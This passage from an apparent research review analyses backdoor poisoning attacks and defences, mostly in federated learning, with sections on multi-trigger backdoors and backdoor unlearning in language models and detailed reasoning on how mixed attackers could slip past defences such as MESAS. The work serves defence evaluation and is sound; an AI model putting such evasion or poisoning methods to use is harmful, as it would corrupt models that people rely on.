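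This study and that of Alex and colleagues each used triggers of different kinds, while Datta's triggers all came from the same random procedure. A model can presumably confuse two scatterings of pixels more easily than a corner patch and a striped background. Such confusion hurts the attackers if their triggers have different target labels. In Datta's tests with four attackers on CIFAR-10, average attack success was 48% when all four had the same target and 20% when each had a different one.

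Similar triggers with a shared target should not hurt each other, and in language models they can help. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained three language models to misclassify texts containing any of three phrases, with 150 poisoned examples for each phrase. Each phrase's success rate was within two percentage points of its rate when trained alone. When they added phrases that the model represents similarly to "James Bond", one of the original triggers, the word "James" alone worked 71% of the time, up from 43%. Adding less similar phrases brought no such gain.

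Lian and colleagues report a comparable result in federated learning. When four clients each planted one piece of a trigger with the same target, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate.

The loss of effectiveness that Datta and colleagues saw among attackers with the same target remains unexplained. It may come from the triggers or training procedure in that study. Several backdoors can normally coexist if the triggers are distinct and each has enough examples. Interference is most likely when similar triggers have different target labels.

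### Defences against simultaneous attacks

Alex and colleagues also tested six existing defences and their own, called BaDLoss. The table shows average attack success rates, in per cent:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | GTSRB, alone | GTSRB, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 89.2 |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6 | 81.1 | 9.7 | 89.2 |
| Activation clustering | 66.3 | 83.2 | 59.5 | 88.8 |
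| Spectral signatures | 21.7 | 46.4 | 50.9 | 80.8 |
| Frequency analysis | 9.9 | 28.5 | 61.2 | 73.9 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 81.3 | 63.9 | 45.5 | 86.2 |
| Cognitive distillation | 50.5 | 67.2 | 69.7 | 81.7 |
| BaDLoss | 4.0 | 8.0 | 32.7 | 10.3 |

The abstract gives averages of 64.5% and 84.3% for the other defences against simultaneous attacks, but these include the undefended model, and without it they are 61.7% and 83.5%. Frequency analysis seems to do fairly well on CIFAR-10 only because it discarded so much data that accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing. Several other defences did little even against one attack at a time, so their failure against the mixture is weak evidence that mixing caused it.

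Neural Cleanse provides the clearest evidence. For each class, it finds the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class, and it flags classes for which this change is much smaller than the median. On the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, it cut the average success rate of single attacks to 9.7%. Against the mixture, its results were identical to those of the undefended model, so it evidently removed nothing. Alex and colleagues point out that if enough classes are under attack, the median becomes small too and no class stands out. This form of masking fits CIFAR-10, where attackers targeted seven of the ten classes, better than GTSRB, where they targeted only six of 43.

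A defence that removes some backdoors may also strengthen others. On CIFAR-10, anti-backdoor learning cut the success rate of the optimised trigger from 99.9% to 5.0% and that of the frequency change from 100% to 14.9%. The single-pixel attack's success rate rose from 35.0% to 71.3%, close to its rate when used alone. This rise could again be variation between runs, but it would also be expected if the other two backdoors had been weakening the single-pixel one.

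BaDLoss examines how the model learns each image. Some earlier defences assume that models learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, and others assume the opposite. Alex and colleagues found that either can happen, depending on the attack. The defender therefore adds 250 images known to be clean, trains the model for 30 passes over the data and records the loss on every image after each pass. If $s_i$ is the list of losses for image $i$, and $N(i)$ contains the lists of the 50 clean images that are most similar to it, the image's score is

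$$a_i=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{g\in N(i)}\lVert s_i-g\rVert$$

The defender discards the 40% of images with the highest scores and retrains the model from scratch.

Against the mixtures, this lowered average attack success to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on GTSRB, but also reduced accuracy by 3.3 and 2.3 percentage points. The striped trigger still worked 34% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the frequency change 49% on GTSRB. Part of the advantage may come from discarding so many images. Only 8% to 10% of the images were poisoned, so at least three quarters of those discarded were clean, and three of the competing defences removed just 15% of the data. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method could choose triggers and poison rates that make the model learn poisoned images the way it learns clean ones.

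In federated learning, the server sees neither the images nor their individual losses, so it cannot run BaDLoss directly.

Removing one backdoor from a model can also suppress others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors in language models with up to eight billion parameters. Some switched the output to French or German, some changed its tone or use of capitals, and some produced a fixed sentence. Training a Llama model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor, although the French trigger never appeared in that training. The same amount of training on clean text left the backdoors intact. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Successfully removing one backdoor is therefore poor evidence about whether the rest are gone.

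### What changes when the server averages updates

In centralised training, the model learns from all the triggers together and can adjust its parameters to fit all of them. In federated learning, a malicious client may train on only its own trigger, and the backdoors then meet when the server averages the updates. Suppose $K$ clients take part, $h$ of them send honest updates, and $c_s$ use attack $s$. The average update is

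$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i=\frac{h}{K}\,\bar\Delta_{\text{honest}}+\sum_s\frac{c_s}{K}\,\bar\Delta_s$$

where each bar marks the average within a group. If two of twenty clients plant a backdoor, their update has a weight of 10%, and opposite changes from other groups can cancel it. A filter alters these weights. If it rejects ten updates but neither of those two, their weight doubles to 20%.

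In federated learning experiments, backdoors have both coexisted and conflicted. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Infighting in the Dark*, had three attackers plant backdoors with different target labels without sharing information. The server drew ten of 100 clients per round, and the attack lasted 100 rounds. With an ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 and no defence, the mean success rate was 31.9%, but the best attacker was 87.7 percentage points ahead of the worst. One attacker exceeded 90%, so the other two must have been below 6%. When all three used A3FL, which keeps adjusting its trigger, the mean was 99.5% and the gap was 0.2 points. Averaging client updates therefore does not by itself prevent backdoors from coexisting. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the conflict to attackers using the same pathways in the network for different outputs.

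In Datta's experiments with two attackers, the mean success rate was 45% and the standard deviation was under five points, so each attacker succeeded about half the time. In the federated experiment, one attacker succeeded and the others failed. Readers cannot tell these outcomes apart from the mean alone.

*Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight independent attackers, each with its own trigger shape and target class. When all eight attacked in every round, the mean success rate was between 77% and 85% on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, individual rates ranged from 27% to 94%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes, all eight backdoors failed, although a lone attacker had averaged 94%. The server selected only ten clients per round, so eight attackers would have been a large majority. These rates are therefore weak evidence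 about attacks where most clients are honest.

When each backdoor is planted also matters. In *Act in Collusion*, Liu, Man and colleagues (2024) had three malicious clients attack a traffic-sign model in different rounds. Each client used a white block in a different part of the image as its trigger, and each had its own target label. When a new backdoor took hold, an earlier one often weakened sharply. They attribute this to conflicting updates, but backdoors also tend to fade when the attack stops. A run with only the first attacker would show how much of the decline the later attackers caused.

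The number of attackers also has a large effect. Lian and colleagues found that using four or more attackers with the same trigger, instead of a single attacker, raised success in every run, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. They note that researchers rarely compare several backdoors with a single backdoor planted by the same attackers.

### Running the mixture without a defence

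Before crediting a defence, the evaluator should run the same mixture of strategies with plain averaging and record each backdoor's success separately. The runs with and without the defence should use the same clients, assignment of strategies, data and random seeds. Several seeds are necessary because a backdoor may succeed in one run and fail in another.

This adds a third measurement to the check that each attack works alone. For attack $s$, let $A_s$ be the success rate when only its own clients attack, $M_s$ the rate in the undefended mixture and $D_s$ the rate in the defended one. Then

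$$A_s-D_s=(A_s-M_s)+(M_s-D_s)$$

The first bracket is the reduction caused by the other attackers, and the second is the reduction caused by the defence. With the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 and spectral signatures as the defence, the three rates were 67.1%, 35.0% and 3.6%. An evaluator who compared only the first and last rates would credit the defence with the full reduction of 63.5 points, although the other attacks caused about half of it.

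The control also guards against discarding an attack too early. On traffic signs, the single-pixel attack would have failed the check if tested alone, and an evaluator who then dropped it would have missed a backdoor with a 93% success rate.

The evaluator should also count how often each trigger produces another attacker's target label. Li, He and colleagues found that one trigger can activate another trigger's backdoor, which the success rate for a trigger's own label would not show. If a defence removes some backdoors and another becomes stronger, the evaluator can repeat the undefended run with honest clients in place of the attackers whose backdoors were removed. If the remaining backdoor is just as strong in that run, it likely became stronger because it lost its competitors.

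## Testing defences that combine several checks

A server that runs several checks should miss fewer attacks than a server that runs one, because an attack that does not change the length of an update may still change its direction. Adaptive attackers should also find it harder to hide, because the changes that get an update past one check can make it fail another. For example, an attacker who shrinks an update to pass a limit on its length may have to concentrate the backdoor in a few parameters, where a check on the largest single change would find it.

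The drawback is that every check can also reject honest clients. Suppose a defence rejects a client if any of its checks does. Each check has a false positive rate of 2.3%, and an attack raises only one of the scores, by three standard deviations. If the checks are independent, the results are:

| Number of checks | False positive rate with unchanged thresholds | Recall with thresholds raised to keep the rate at 2.3% |
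|---|---|---|
| 1 (the right one) | 2.3% | 84% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 77% |
| 6 | 13% | 64% |
| 20 | 37% | 49% |

A single check catches only 2% of attacks that don't change the score it measures. Six checks with raised thresholds catch 64% whichever score the attack changes, so combining them is worthwhile for a defender who cannot predict the attack. Real checks overlap, so adding more raises false positives more slowly than the table shows, but each new check also adds less protection.

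### How MESAS filters a round

The hybrid defences of Yue and colleagues run whole aggregation rules side by side. MESAS, which Krauß and Dmitrienko published in 2023, instead runs many statistical tests on the same set of client models. The server takes six measurements of each model:

- its distance from the global model
- its angle to the global model
- the number of parameters that increased during training
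- the variance of its parameters
- the largest change to any parameter
- the smallest change to any parameter that changed at all

It takes them for the whole model and again for each layer, because a backdoor in one layer may hardly affect the total.

The server then examines each measurement separately. It finds the median across clients, which should be honest if most clients are, and splits the other values into those above and below it. Without an attack, the two halves should lie at similar distances from the median. A t-test compares the average distances, Levene's test compares their spread, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares their whole distributions. A fourth rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean.

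If a test is significant, the server sorts the values into two clusters and marks the clients in the smaller one. Once it has examined every measurement, it removes all the marked clients and starts again with the rest. When no test is significant, it stops and averages the remaining models.

Repeating the checks should help against masking, because a second pass can catch attackers that the first missed because of more extreme ones. A single pass could even remove several attacks if they show up in different measurements. Krauß and Dmitrienko therefore argue that MESAS can remove different kinds of attack in one round. They base this only on its design, as none of their experiments, including those in the appendices, combines attacks.

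They did test whether one attacker could satisfy all six measurements. Their adaptive attacker matched honest clients on distance, angle, largest change and smallest change, but stood out in the variance or in the number of increased parameters. In a few runs it matched the variance too, but main-task accuracy fell sharply. It never matched the number of increased parameters, partly because a small change to a parameter usually leaves that number unchanged, so ordinary training gets no signal about how to adjust it.

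Attackers may eventually overcome this obstacle. When Fenaux and colleagues cannot train against a detector's score directly, they train against a smooth substitute. In 2024, Krauß and colleagues presented a method that automatically keeps several measurements within acceptable ranges at once.

### Results against one attack at a time

In the default test, nine of 20 clients plant a pixel-pattern backdoor, and all clients hold similar data. In the strongly non-IID test, clients hold random proportions of each class and lack some classes entirely. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

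| Defence | Similar data | Strongly non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 42.94 | 77.37 |
| Krum | 83.53 | 89.07 |
| FLAME | 79.17 | 79.17 |
| Median | 44.60 | 52.75 |
| FLTrust | 23.08 | 81.61 |
| FoolsGold (compares update directions in the last layer) | 1.85 | 76.03 |
| MESAS | 1.85 | 2.37 |

When the clients had similar data, the model under MESAS had the same accuracy and attack success rate as one built from the eleven honest clients alone, so the filter evidently made no mistakes. With non-IID data, the honest clients alone would have given an attack success rate of 12.71%, which differs from the rate under MESAS. MESAS therefore did not keep exactly the eleven honest clients, and it probably rejected some of them.

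These figures come from a single attacked round, after 50 rounds of honest training. When Krauß and Dmitrienko used a first-round model and strongly non-IID data, attack success was 41.64% under MESAS and 23.02% under FLTrust. The honest clients alone gave 37.97%, so the attack added little under MESAS. Averaging such different models cut main-task accuracy from about 60% to 36%, and the damaged model often chose the target label by mistake. FLTrust probably did better because it gives most updates very small weights, so the global model barely changed.

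The main comparison tests nine attacks, six of them backdoors, separately. MESAS kept the success rate of every backdoor below 4%.

### Mixtures that could defeat the tests

Nine identical attackers are an easy case for the t-test. Suppose honest clients have almost the same value on some measurement, and $k$ of the 20 clients are attackers who all lie equally far above it. The ten values in the upper half then include all $k$ attackers, and however far away they are, the test statistic is at most about

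$$t=3\sqrt{\frac{k}{10-k}}$$

For nine attackers this is 9, which is overwhelming evidence of an attack. For three it is only 1.96, which gives a p-value of 0.065, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 6.5% of the time without an attack. MESAS requires a p-value below 0.0001 when clients hold similar data, and below 0.03 even at its most lenient setting.

A mixture can produce such small groups. If nine malicious clients divide equally among three attacks, and each attack shows up in a different measurement, no measurement has more than three unusual values. The three-standard-deviation rule would not help, because three equally extreme clients out of 20 are never more than 2.4 standard deviations from the mean. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would not help either, because with 20 clients its p-value can fall to 0.0001 only if the two halves do not overlap.

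The remaining test is Levene's, and its result depends on the version. The original, which measures spread around the mean, gives a p-value of about 0.000002 and would catch the attackers, but a common variant that uses the median gives 0.065 and would miss them. Anyone reimplementing MESAS should check which version their software uses.

Krauß and Dmitrienko reason that tests with nine attackers also cover smaller numbers, because MESAS removes attackers gradually. This follows only if MESAS removes them over several passes. It may remove nine identical attackers in the first pass, in which case it would never be tested on a smaller group.

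Attackers who deviate in opposite directions could also be a problem. Suppose five attackers raise the variance of their parameters and four lower it by the same amount. Values above and below the median then lie at similar distances from it, so the first three tests detect almost nothing. The fourth rule does not flag the attackers either, because they are at most about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean. MESAS would have caught all nine if they had deviated in the same direction. Other measurements may still expose these attackers, but the adaptive attacker remained visible only in variance and the number of increased parameters, and attackers can shift both of these in either direction.

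An evaluator can test for these weaknesses with three mixtures:

- attacks that show up in different measurements
- attacks that change one measurement by different amounts in the same direction
- attacks that change one measurement in opposite directions

The evaluator should record which measurement led to each malicious client's removal, and on which pass. The evaluator could also run the same mixtures with a version of MESAS that stops after one pass, to see how much the later passes contribute.

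### Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux and colleagues combine defences according to an attack's deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. They use "anvil" for defences that work best against large deviations, such as filters like Krum and limits like clipping. They use "hammer" for defences that remove weakly planted backdoors from the global model, for instance by training it further on clean data.

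According to Fenaux and colleagues' theory, the anvil stops every attack with $\delta>\delta_1$ and the hammer stops every attack with $\delta<\delta_2$. Only attacks in the gap between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$ can succeed, and there is no gap if $\delta_2\ge\delta_1$. The rule is therefore to combine one defence of each kind. They conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no gap, but they do not prove it.

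By this rule, several earlier combinations are flawed. One combines further training with pruning (removing parts of the network), and both methods are hammers. Of the three earlier combinations they discuss, Fenaux and colleagues tested only FLAME, which they broke with two malicious clients out of 20. They expected the other two to fail because they had already broken one component of each.

Their own hammer trains the model further on clean data while limiting the size of each training step. It works well with clean data equal in size to 4% of the training set, slightly less than one client holds. The table shows how many malicious clients out of 20 their adaptive attacker needed on CIFAR-10. This attacker knows the defence and sees every honest update before sending its own.

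| Anvil | Clients needed against the anvil alone | Clients needed against both | Attack success against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% |
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median-of-means (median of group averages) | 2 | 2 | 84.7% |

Three pairs withstood eight malicious clients, the most that Fenaux and colleagues tested, and did so again on non-IID data and on handwritten digits. This is a strong result against such a well-informed attacker. But they count a defence as broken only if attack success exceeds 50%, and a backdoor that works on 35.5% of triggered inputs could still do harm. The last two rows also show that following the rule does not guarantee success.

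The hammer works on the global model, so adding it does not make the server reject more clients, but it can reduce accuracy. With eight malicious clients, adding the hammer to Krum lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 76.0%, although accuracy rose slightly for Multi-Metrics.

### Attackers at both ends in the same round

Each run used one attack, so the results do not show whether a pair can handle large and small deviations in the same round. The theory does not show this either, because $\delta$ averages over all malicious clients. If four clients deviate strongly in one direction and four deviate equally in the opposite direction, $\delta$ is zero. This would count as a weak attack under the theory, although every malicious update is far from the honest ones. If the filter removed only one group, the other could have its full effect.

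Measuring each strategy's deviation separately would solve this problem. The guarantee would still require that the anvil not miss one attack because another is present, and that the hammer be able to remove several weak backdoors at once.

Masking can violate the first condition. In the two-cluster example, one attacker at 10 allowed eight attackers at 3 to pass, in effect raising $\delta_1$ for them. If a deviation of 3 is too large for the hammer to repair, the gap opens again, even though the pair stops each attack when it is used alone.

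Krum should be less vulnerable to this than a filter that splits clients into two clusters. With 20 clients and a limit of eight malicious ones, Krum scores each update by its distance from the ten nearest other updates. For an honest client, at least eleven of the other updates are also honest, so a few extreme updates would not normally affect its score.

To test this, an evaluator could divide eight malicious clients between a large-deviation attack and a small-deviation one in all nine ways, using a different trigger for each attack. Measuring each attack's success rate before and after the hammer would show which part of the defence failed.

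### Later tests

Fenaux and colleagues did not test MESAS because its code was not public. They expect their attack on Multi-Metrics to work against MESAS too, since both defences filter clients by several measurements.

Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*, tested leading defences with a server that selected clients at random. Backdoors got past all of them, usually with a 100% success rate. Ali and colleagues point out that with random selection, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in some rounds, which misleads any defence that trusts the largest cluster.

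MESAS also treats the larger cluster as benign. If 45 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 20, at least half of those drawn are malicious in about two rounds out of five. In rounds where malicious clients are a clear majority, the median is likely to come from one of them, and running more tests based on that median does not help.

### Counting the honest clients removed

Krauß and Dmitrienko call the choice of significance level the major limitation of MESAS. They used 0.0001 when clients held similar data, 0.001 when each client's data favoured one class, and 0.03 when the data were strongly non-IID. The server cannot see the clients' data, so in practice the defender would have to guess which level to use.

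The choice of significance level strongly affects false alarms because MESAS runs so many tests. For a network with 18 layers, it takes six measurements of each layer and of the whole model, and runs three tests on each measurement, for a total of 342 tests per pass. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a pass without attackers would be 3% at the strictest level, 29% at the middle one and almost 100% at the most lenient. The tests overlap heavily, so the real probabilities are lower. But a single false alarm can remove several clients, because the server discards a whole cluster.

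The three-standard-deviation rule adds false alarms at any significance level. If 20 honest values follow a normal distribution, at least one breaks the rule about 1% of the time, and the server applies the rule to 114 sets of values. With eleven clients, the rule almost never raises an alarm, because no value can be more than 3.02 standard deviations from the mean. A test in which MESAS first removes nine attackers and then examines eleven honest clients is therefore weak evidence about false alarms in a round with 20 honest clients and no attackers.

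The published error counts are hard to interpret. Krauß and Dmitrienko report a "false negative rate" of 81% against the clean-label backdoor, which seems to mean that MESAS removed nine of the eleven honest clients. This loss barely showed in main-task accuracy, which was 62.2%, compared with 63.6% for all eleven. For two other experiments, they report one false negative in the main text and one false positive in the appendix. In one of these, which used a smaller network, the attack success rate was 10.8% under MESAS, 10.3% with no defence and 5.8% with honest clients alone. It is hard to see how a filter that made only one mistake could produce that result.

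Fenaux and colleagues do not report what share of honest clients is removed. Krum keeps only one update, so with twelve honest clients it rejects at least eleven of them every round, even when a hammer is added.

To measure these harms, an evaluator needs runs with and without attackers. Dao and colleagues train a model from scratch with each defence and no attack, to measure how much the defence alone lowers accuracy. It also helps to count rejections for each client, as *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* does for FedMAST. In one test, five clients accounted for 8% of honest appearances but 28% of false positives.

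## Testing defences trained on simulated attacks

Some defences are trained on simulated attacks. The server simulates federated training with malicious clients and uses the results to train a detector or a program that adjusts the server's settings. An evaluator can measure how well such a defence generalises by training it on some attacks and testing it on others.

Other learned defences, such as *GShield*, need no training attacks because they learn only what honest updates look like. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020) presents another, for cases where nobody can predict the malicious updates. A defence trained on attacks can learn which parts of an update those attacks change, but this may not help against an attack that changes other parts.

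### How attack-adaptive aggregation weights clients

In *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*, Wan and Chen (2021) trained a small neural network to give malicious updates less weight in the average. The server simulates federated training on its own test data, three times for each attack. The malicious updates in the simulation are labelled, and the server trains the network on two of the runs and validates it on the third.

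In real training, the server processes each round in five steps:

1. It compresses every layer of the updates, keeping the directions in which they vary.
2. It takes the median of the updates as a first estimate of the honest average.
3. Two trained networks convert the estimate and each update into short vectors. The server computes the cosine similarity $s_i$ between them, which should be close to 1 for an honest client and −1 for a malicious one.
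4. It gives client $i$ the weight $w_i=e^{cs_i}/\sum_j e^{cs_j}$, with $c=10$, and sets the weight to zero if it is less than half an equal share.
5. It uses the weighted average as the new estimate and repeats steps 3 and 4, for five passes in all.

The detector weights each client using the median and the other clients' scores, so its recall may change with the mix of attacks.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

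Wan and Chen trained three versions of the defence, one on backdoors, one on an untargeted attack that reverses the sign of the update, and one on both. They tested each version on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, of which up to four were malicious. The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs:

| Attacks used in training | Backdoor success, 2 malicious | 3 malicious | 4 malicious | Accuracy under sign reversal, 2 malicious | 3 malicious | 4 malicious |
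|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 5.6 | 6.3 | 13.0 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 59.8 |
| Sign reversal | 10.1 | 9.4 | 34.2 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| Both | 8.2 | 13.1 | 38.0 | 68.5 | 66.7 | 44.7 |

Training the defence on a different attack from the one it faced still helped a great deal. With four of the ten clients malicious, the backdoor succeeded 91.0% of the time under plain averaging, but only 34.2% of the time when the defence had been trained only on sign reversal. The choice of training attack mattered mainly with four malicious clients and made little difference with two or three. Wan and Chen kept images of the target class in the test, so a success rate of up to about 10% may mean that there was no working backdoor.

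Their explanation for the transfer is that reversing the sign changes every parameter, so the network learns to monitor all of them, including those that a backdoor changes.

Training on both attacks gave the worst results against four malicious clients in both tests. Wan and Chen suggest that learning to detect one attack causes more false alarms in the other attack's scenario, which makes the network more cautious. With only three runs and no measure of their spread, this is weak evidence of a general rule, but it does show that evaluators should not assume that training on more attacks makes a defence stronger. The tests also do not show how the defence handles mixtures of attacks, because all the malicious clients in a run used the same one.

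Wan and Chen found a similar result when they changed the trigger. They trained the defence on one pattern in the top-left corner of the image and tested it on shifted and stretched versions. It generalised well with one or two malicious clients, but not with three or four. They argue that when several updates share an unfamiliar feature, the network cannot distinguish an attack from honest images with an object in that place. If so, attackers who each use a different new trigger might be easier to catch than attackers who share one.

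Wan and Chen suggest lowering $c$ when real attackers may differ from the simulated ones, because more equal weights reduce the harm from false alarms. But lowering $c$ also removes much of the protection. When they removed $c$ from the formula, the backdoor's success rate with two malicious clients rose from 5.6% to 57.4%.

### The meta-Stackelberg defence

Li and colleagues designed their meta-Stackelberg defence for mixed attacks. It learns a policy, a rule that chooses the server's settings each round based on the state of the global model. The policy sets three numbers: the maximum length of an update, the fraction of extreme values that a trimmed mean discards, and the strength of a final repair to the model. The repair either limits how strongly neurons can respond or removes some of them. The policy never labels a client as malicious, so evaluators cannot measure its recall or false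 positive rate and must use attack success rate and main-task accuracy instead.

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. Here the defender commits to a policy without knowing the joint attack type $\xi$ (the objective, method and configuration of every malicious client). It knows only a probability distribution $Q$ over possible types. Li and colleagues look for the policy that will perform best on average after the server has adjusted it to the attack it actually meets:

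$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[J\big(\theta+\eta\,\hat\nabla J(\tau),\;\phi^*_{\xi},\;\xi\big)\Big]$$

The numbers $\theta$ define the starting policy, and $J$ is the defender's total reward over a run. The server uses a record $\tau$ of training under attack to estimate $\hat\nabla J(\tau)$, the direction of change that would raise the reward fastest, and adjusts the policy by a step of size $\eta$ in that direction. The attacker's strategy $\phi^*_{\xi}$ is the best response to the adjusted policy.

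Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the plain Bayesian solution, which is the best single policy on average and never changes. In the earlier example with strategies C and D, a Bayesian defender who considers both equally likely would keep the compromise detector, with 77% recall. A defender who can adjust could switch to a specialised detector with 84% recall once it was clear that every attacker was using C. If half the attackers used C and half used D, adjusting would gain little, because the compromise is already close to the best response.

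The server first trains the policy in a simulator. In each of 100 iterations, it samples ten attacks and, for each one, improves a copy of the policy against that attack in a simulated training run. It then moves the original policy towards the average of the improved copies. In real training, the server keeps improving the policy for only 50 of 500 rounds on MNIST and 100 of 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

The server cannot observe the true attack success rate, so it estimates the reward from generated images and simulated triggers. Li and colleagues' reward formula contains only the loss on ordinary inputs, which a good backdoor barely changes, but their description of real training includes triggers. Anyone who reimplements the defence should therefore check how the reward is calculated.

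### Results against mixed attacks

The mixed tests used a simpler version of the defence, which Li and colleagues call meta-RL. They pre-trained it on runs with no attack and on four fixed attacks: two untargeted ones, a backdoor with a single trigger, and a distributed backdoor whose clients each plant part of a trigger. They then combined these same attacks in pairs. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with main-task accuracy in brackets, all in per cent:

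| Defence | Single-trigger backdoor alone | With an untargeted attack | Distributed backdoor alone | With an untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 (71.4) | 82.2 (31.0) | 78.2 (70.1) | 18.2 (11.2) |
| Trimmed mean | 100.0 (70.3) | 100.0 (64.2) | 77.4 (69.0) | 73.1 (64.4) |
| FLTrust | 100.0 (71.5) | 100.0 (69.1) | 80.5 (70.1) | 76.2 (70.1) |
| Clipping and median | 53.4 (52.0) | 57.8 (51.0) | 62.6 (49.4) | 63.4 (48.4) |
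| FLTrust and neuron clipping | 10.6 (71.0) | 2.7 (68.2) | 99.5 (66.2) | 84.2 (60.3) |
| Meta-RL | 1.4 (71.1) | 0.3 (69.5) | 28.4 (67.0) | 21.4 (69.3) |

Meta-RL did best overall against both mixtures. Its advantage over FLTrust with neuron clipping was small in the first mixture and very large in the second. (That rival's two figures for the single-trigger backdoor alone are identical to its figures with no attack, to four digits, so one pair may be a copying error.)

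The mixtures do not seem to have caused the other defences' failures. Each defence that let a backdoor through in a mixture also let it through alone, where the attack's success rate was at most five percentage points lower. FreqFed, by contrast, withstood two attacks separately but failed against the combination. The table is good evidence that meta-RL can handle two kinds of attack in one run, but it provides little evidence about whether meta-RL prevents masking.

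How often the two attacks met in the same round is also uncertain. The server drew ten of 100 clients per round. With the default five backdoor clients and ten untargeted attackers, only about 27% of rounds would contain both kinds. (It would be about 37% with twenty untargeted attackers, the number in the paper's appendix.)

The second mixture also shows that an undefended run can be a misleading control. The backdoor succeeded slightly more often under meta-RL (21.4%) than with no defence (18.2%), but only because the untargeted attack had reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 11.2%. Under FLTrust, accuracy stayed at 70.1% and the backdoor succeeded 76.2% of the time. When a mixture includes an untargeted attack, the evaluator should therefore add a run in which honest clients replace the untargeted attackers.

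All these results come from fixed random seeds, and Li and colleagues do not report how much the results vary. The mixtures combine attacks in new ways, but every attack in them also appeared in pre-training.

### Learned attackers as training opponents

The full defence, which Li and colleagues call meta-SG, prepares for unknown attacks by training against attackers that also learn. One of these attackers comes from *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023). It knows the server's defence and practises against a simulation of it using reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error to obtain a reward. When the server used Krum or median, the attacker's backdoor reached a success rate of nearly 100% within 100 rounds. When the server used clipping, this took 220 rounds, while an ordinary attack stayed below 50%. The backdoor still worked 80% of the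 time 200 rounds after the attack had stopped, compared with less than 40% for the other attacks tested.

Such an attacker is hard to defend against, but it is not a mixed population. Li, Wu and colleagues make all the malicious clients take the same action. Li and colleagues keep this restriction for clients under the same attacker. They propose training against a learned untargeted attacker and a learned backdoor attacker together, but report no results for meta-SG against a mixture of attackers.

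Training against learned attackers improved transfer. Meta-RL, which was trained only on fixed attacks, adapted slowly to a learned untargeted attacker on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. Meta-SG coped with that attacker and with a fixed untargeted attack that was not in its training. Against the fixed attack, it did only slightly worse than a version trained on both groups of attacks.

On MNIST, Li and colleagues also tested meta-SG against two new adaptive attacks, both untargeted. Accuracy was 86.9% and 87.2%, slightly higher than the 86.5% against the attacker used in pre-training. But one of the new attackers was a restricted version of the pre-training attacker that could adjust one number instead of three, so it should have been easier to resist.

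The evidence on unseen backdoors is weaker. On MNIST, meta-SG held the single-trigger backdoor to 0.9%, the distributed one to 22.6% and the learned attacker to 21.0%. The first two were not on its list of training opponents, but Li and colleagues mention that pre-training used the distributed attack's trigger pieces, so that attack was not wholly new. The distributed attack also did about as well as the learned one, which was supposedly stronger, perhaps because it had 20 malicious clients instead of five. This raises doubts about their argument that a defence trained on the worst case will do better against weaker attacks with similar goals.

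Missing information about the backdoor hurt the defence more. When Li and colleagues gave the server the trigger, the target label and real client data, meta-SG removed the backdoor. When the target label was unknown, the defence became unstable because its policy sometimes defended the wrong label. When the trigger was unknown, the attack success rate was still nearly 50% at the end of training on CIFAR-10. Results improved considerably when the server reconstructed images from clients' updates and used those images and the model to infer the trigger.

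### Pre-training without adjustment, and the reverse

Li and colleagues also tested the two stages of the defence separately, against an untargeted attack. The table gives main-task accuracy in per cent. The last row comes from their other tests of the same attack, with meta-SG on MNIST and meta-RL on CIFAR-10:

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 90.2 | 70.8 |
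| Pre-training only | 61.3 | 12.8 |
| Adjustment only | 41.3 | 37.6 |
| Both stages | 89.5 | 68.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the pre-trained policy alone did no better than plain averaging, which reached 13.7% under the same attack. Protection therefore depended on the adjustment period.

Malicious clients could exploit this by playing the null strategy until the adjustment period ends. The server would then face the attack with a policy adjusted to a system without attackers. Li and colleagues did not test this, and their game assumes that the attack type stays the same throughout a run. An evaluator could test it by starting the same attack before, during and after the adjustment period. It would also help to repeat the comparison in the table with backdoors, since results for an untargeted attack give no evidence about them.

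### What the generalisation bound requires

Li and colleagues prove a bound on how much performance can change when the defence meets a new attack. Let $V_{\text{seen}}$ be its average reward, after adjustment, on the $m$ attacks used in pre-training, and $V_{\text{new}}$ its reward on the new one. Then

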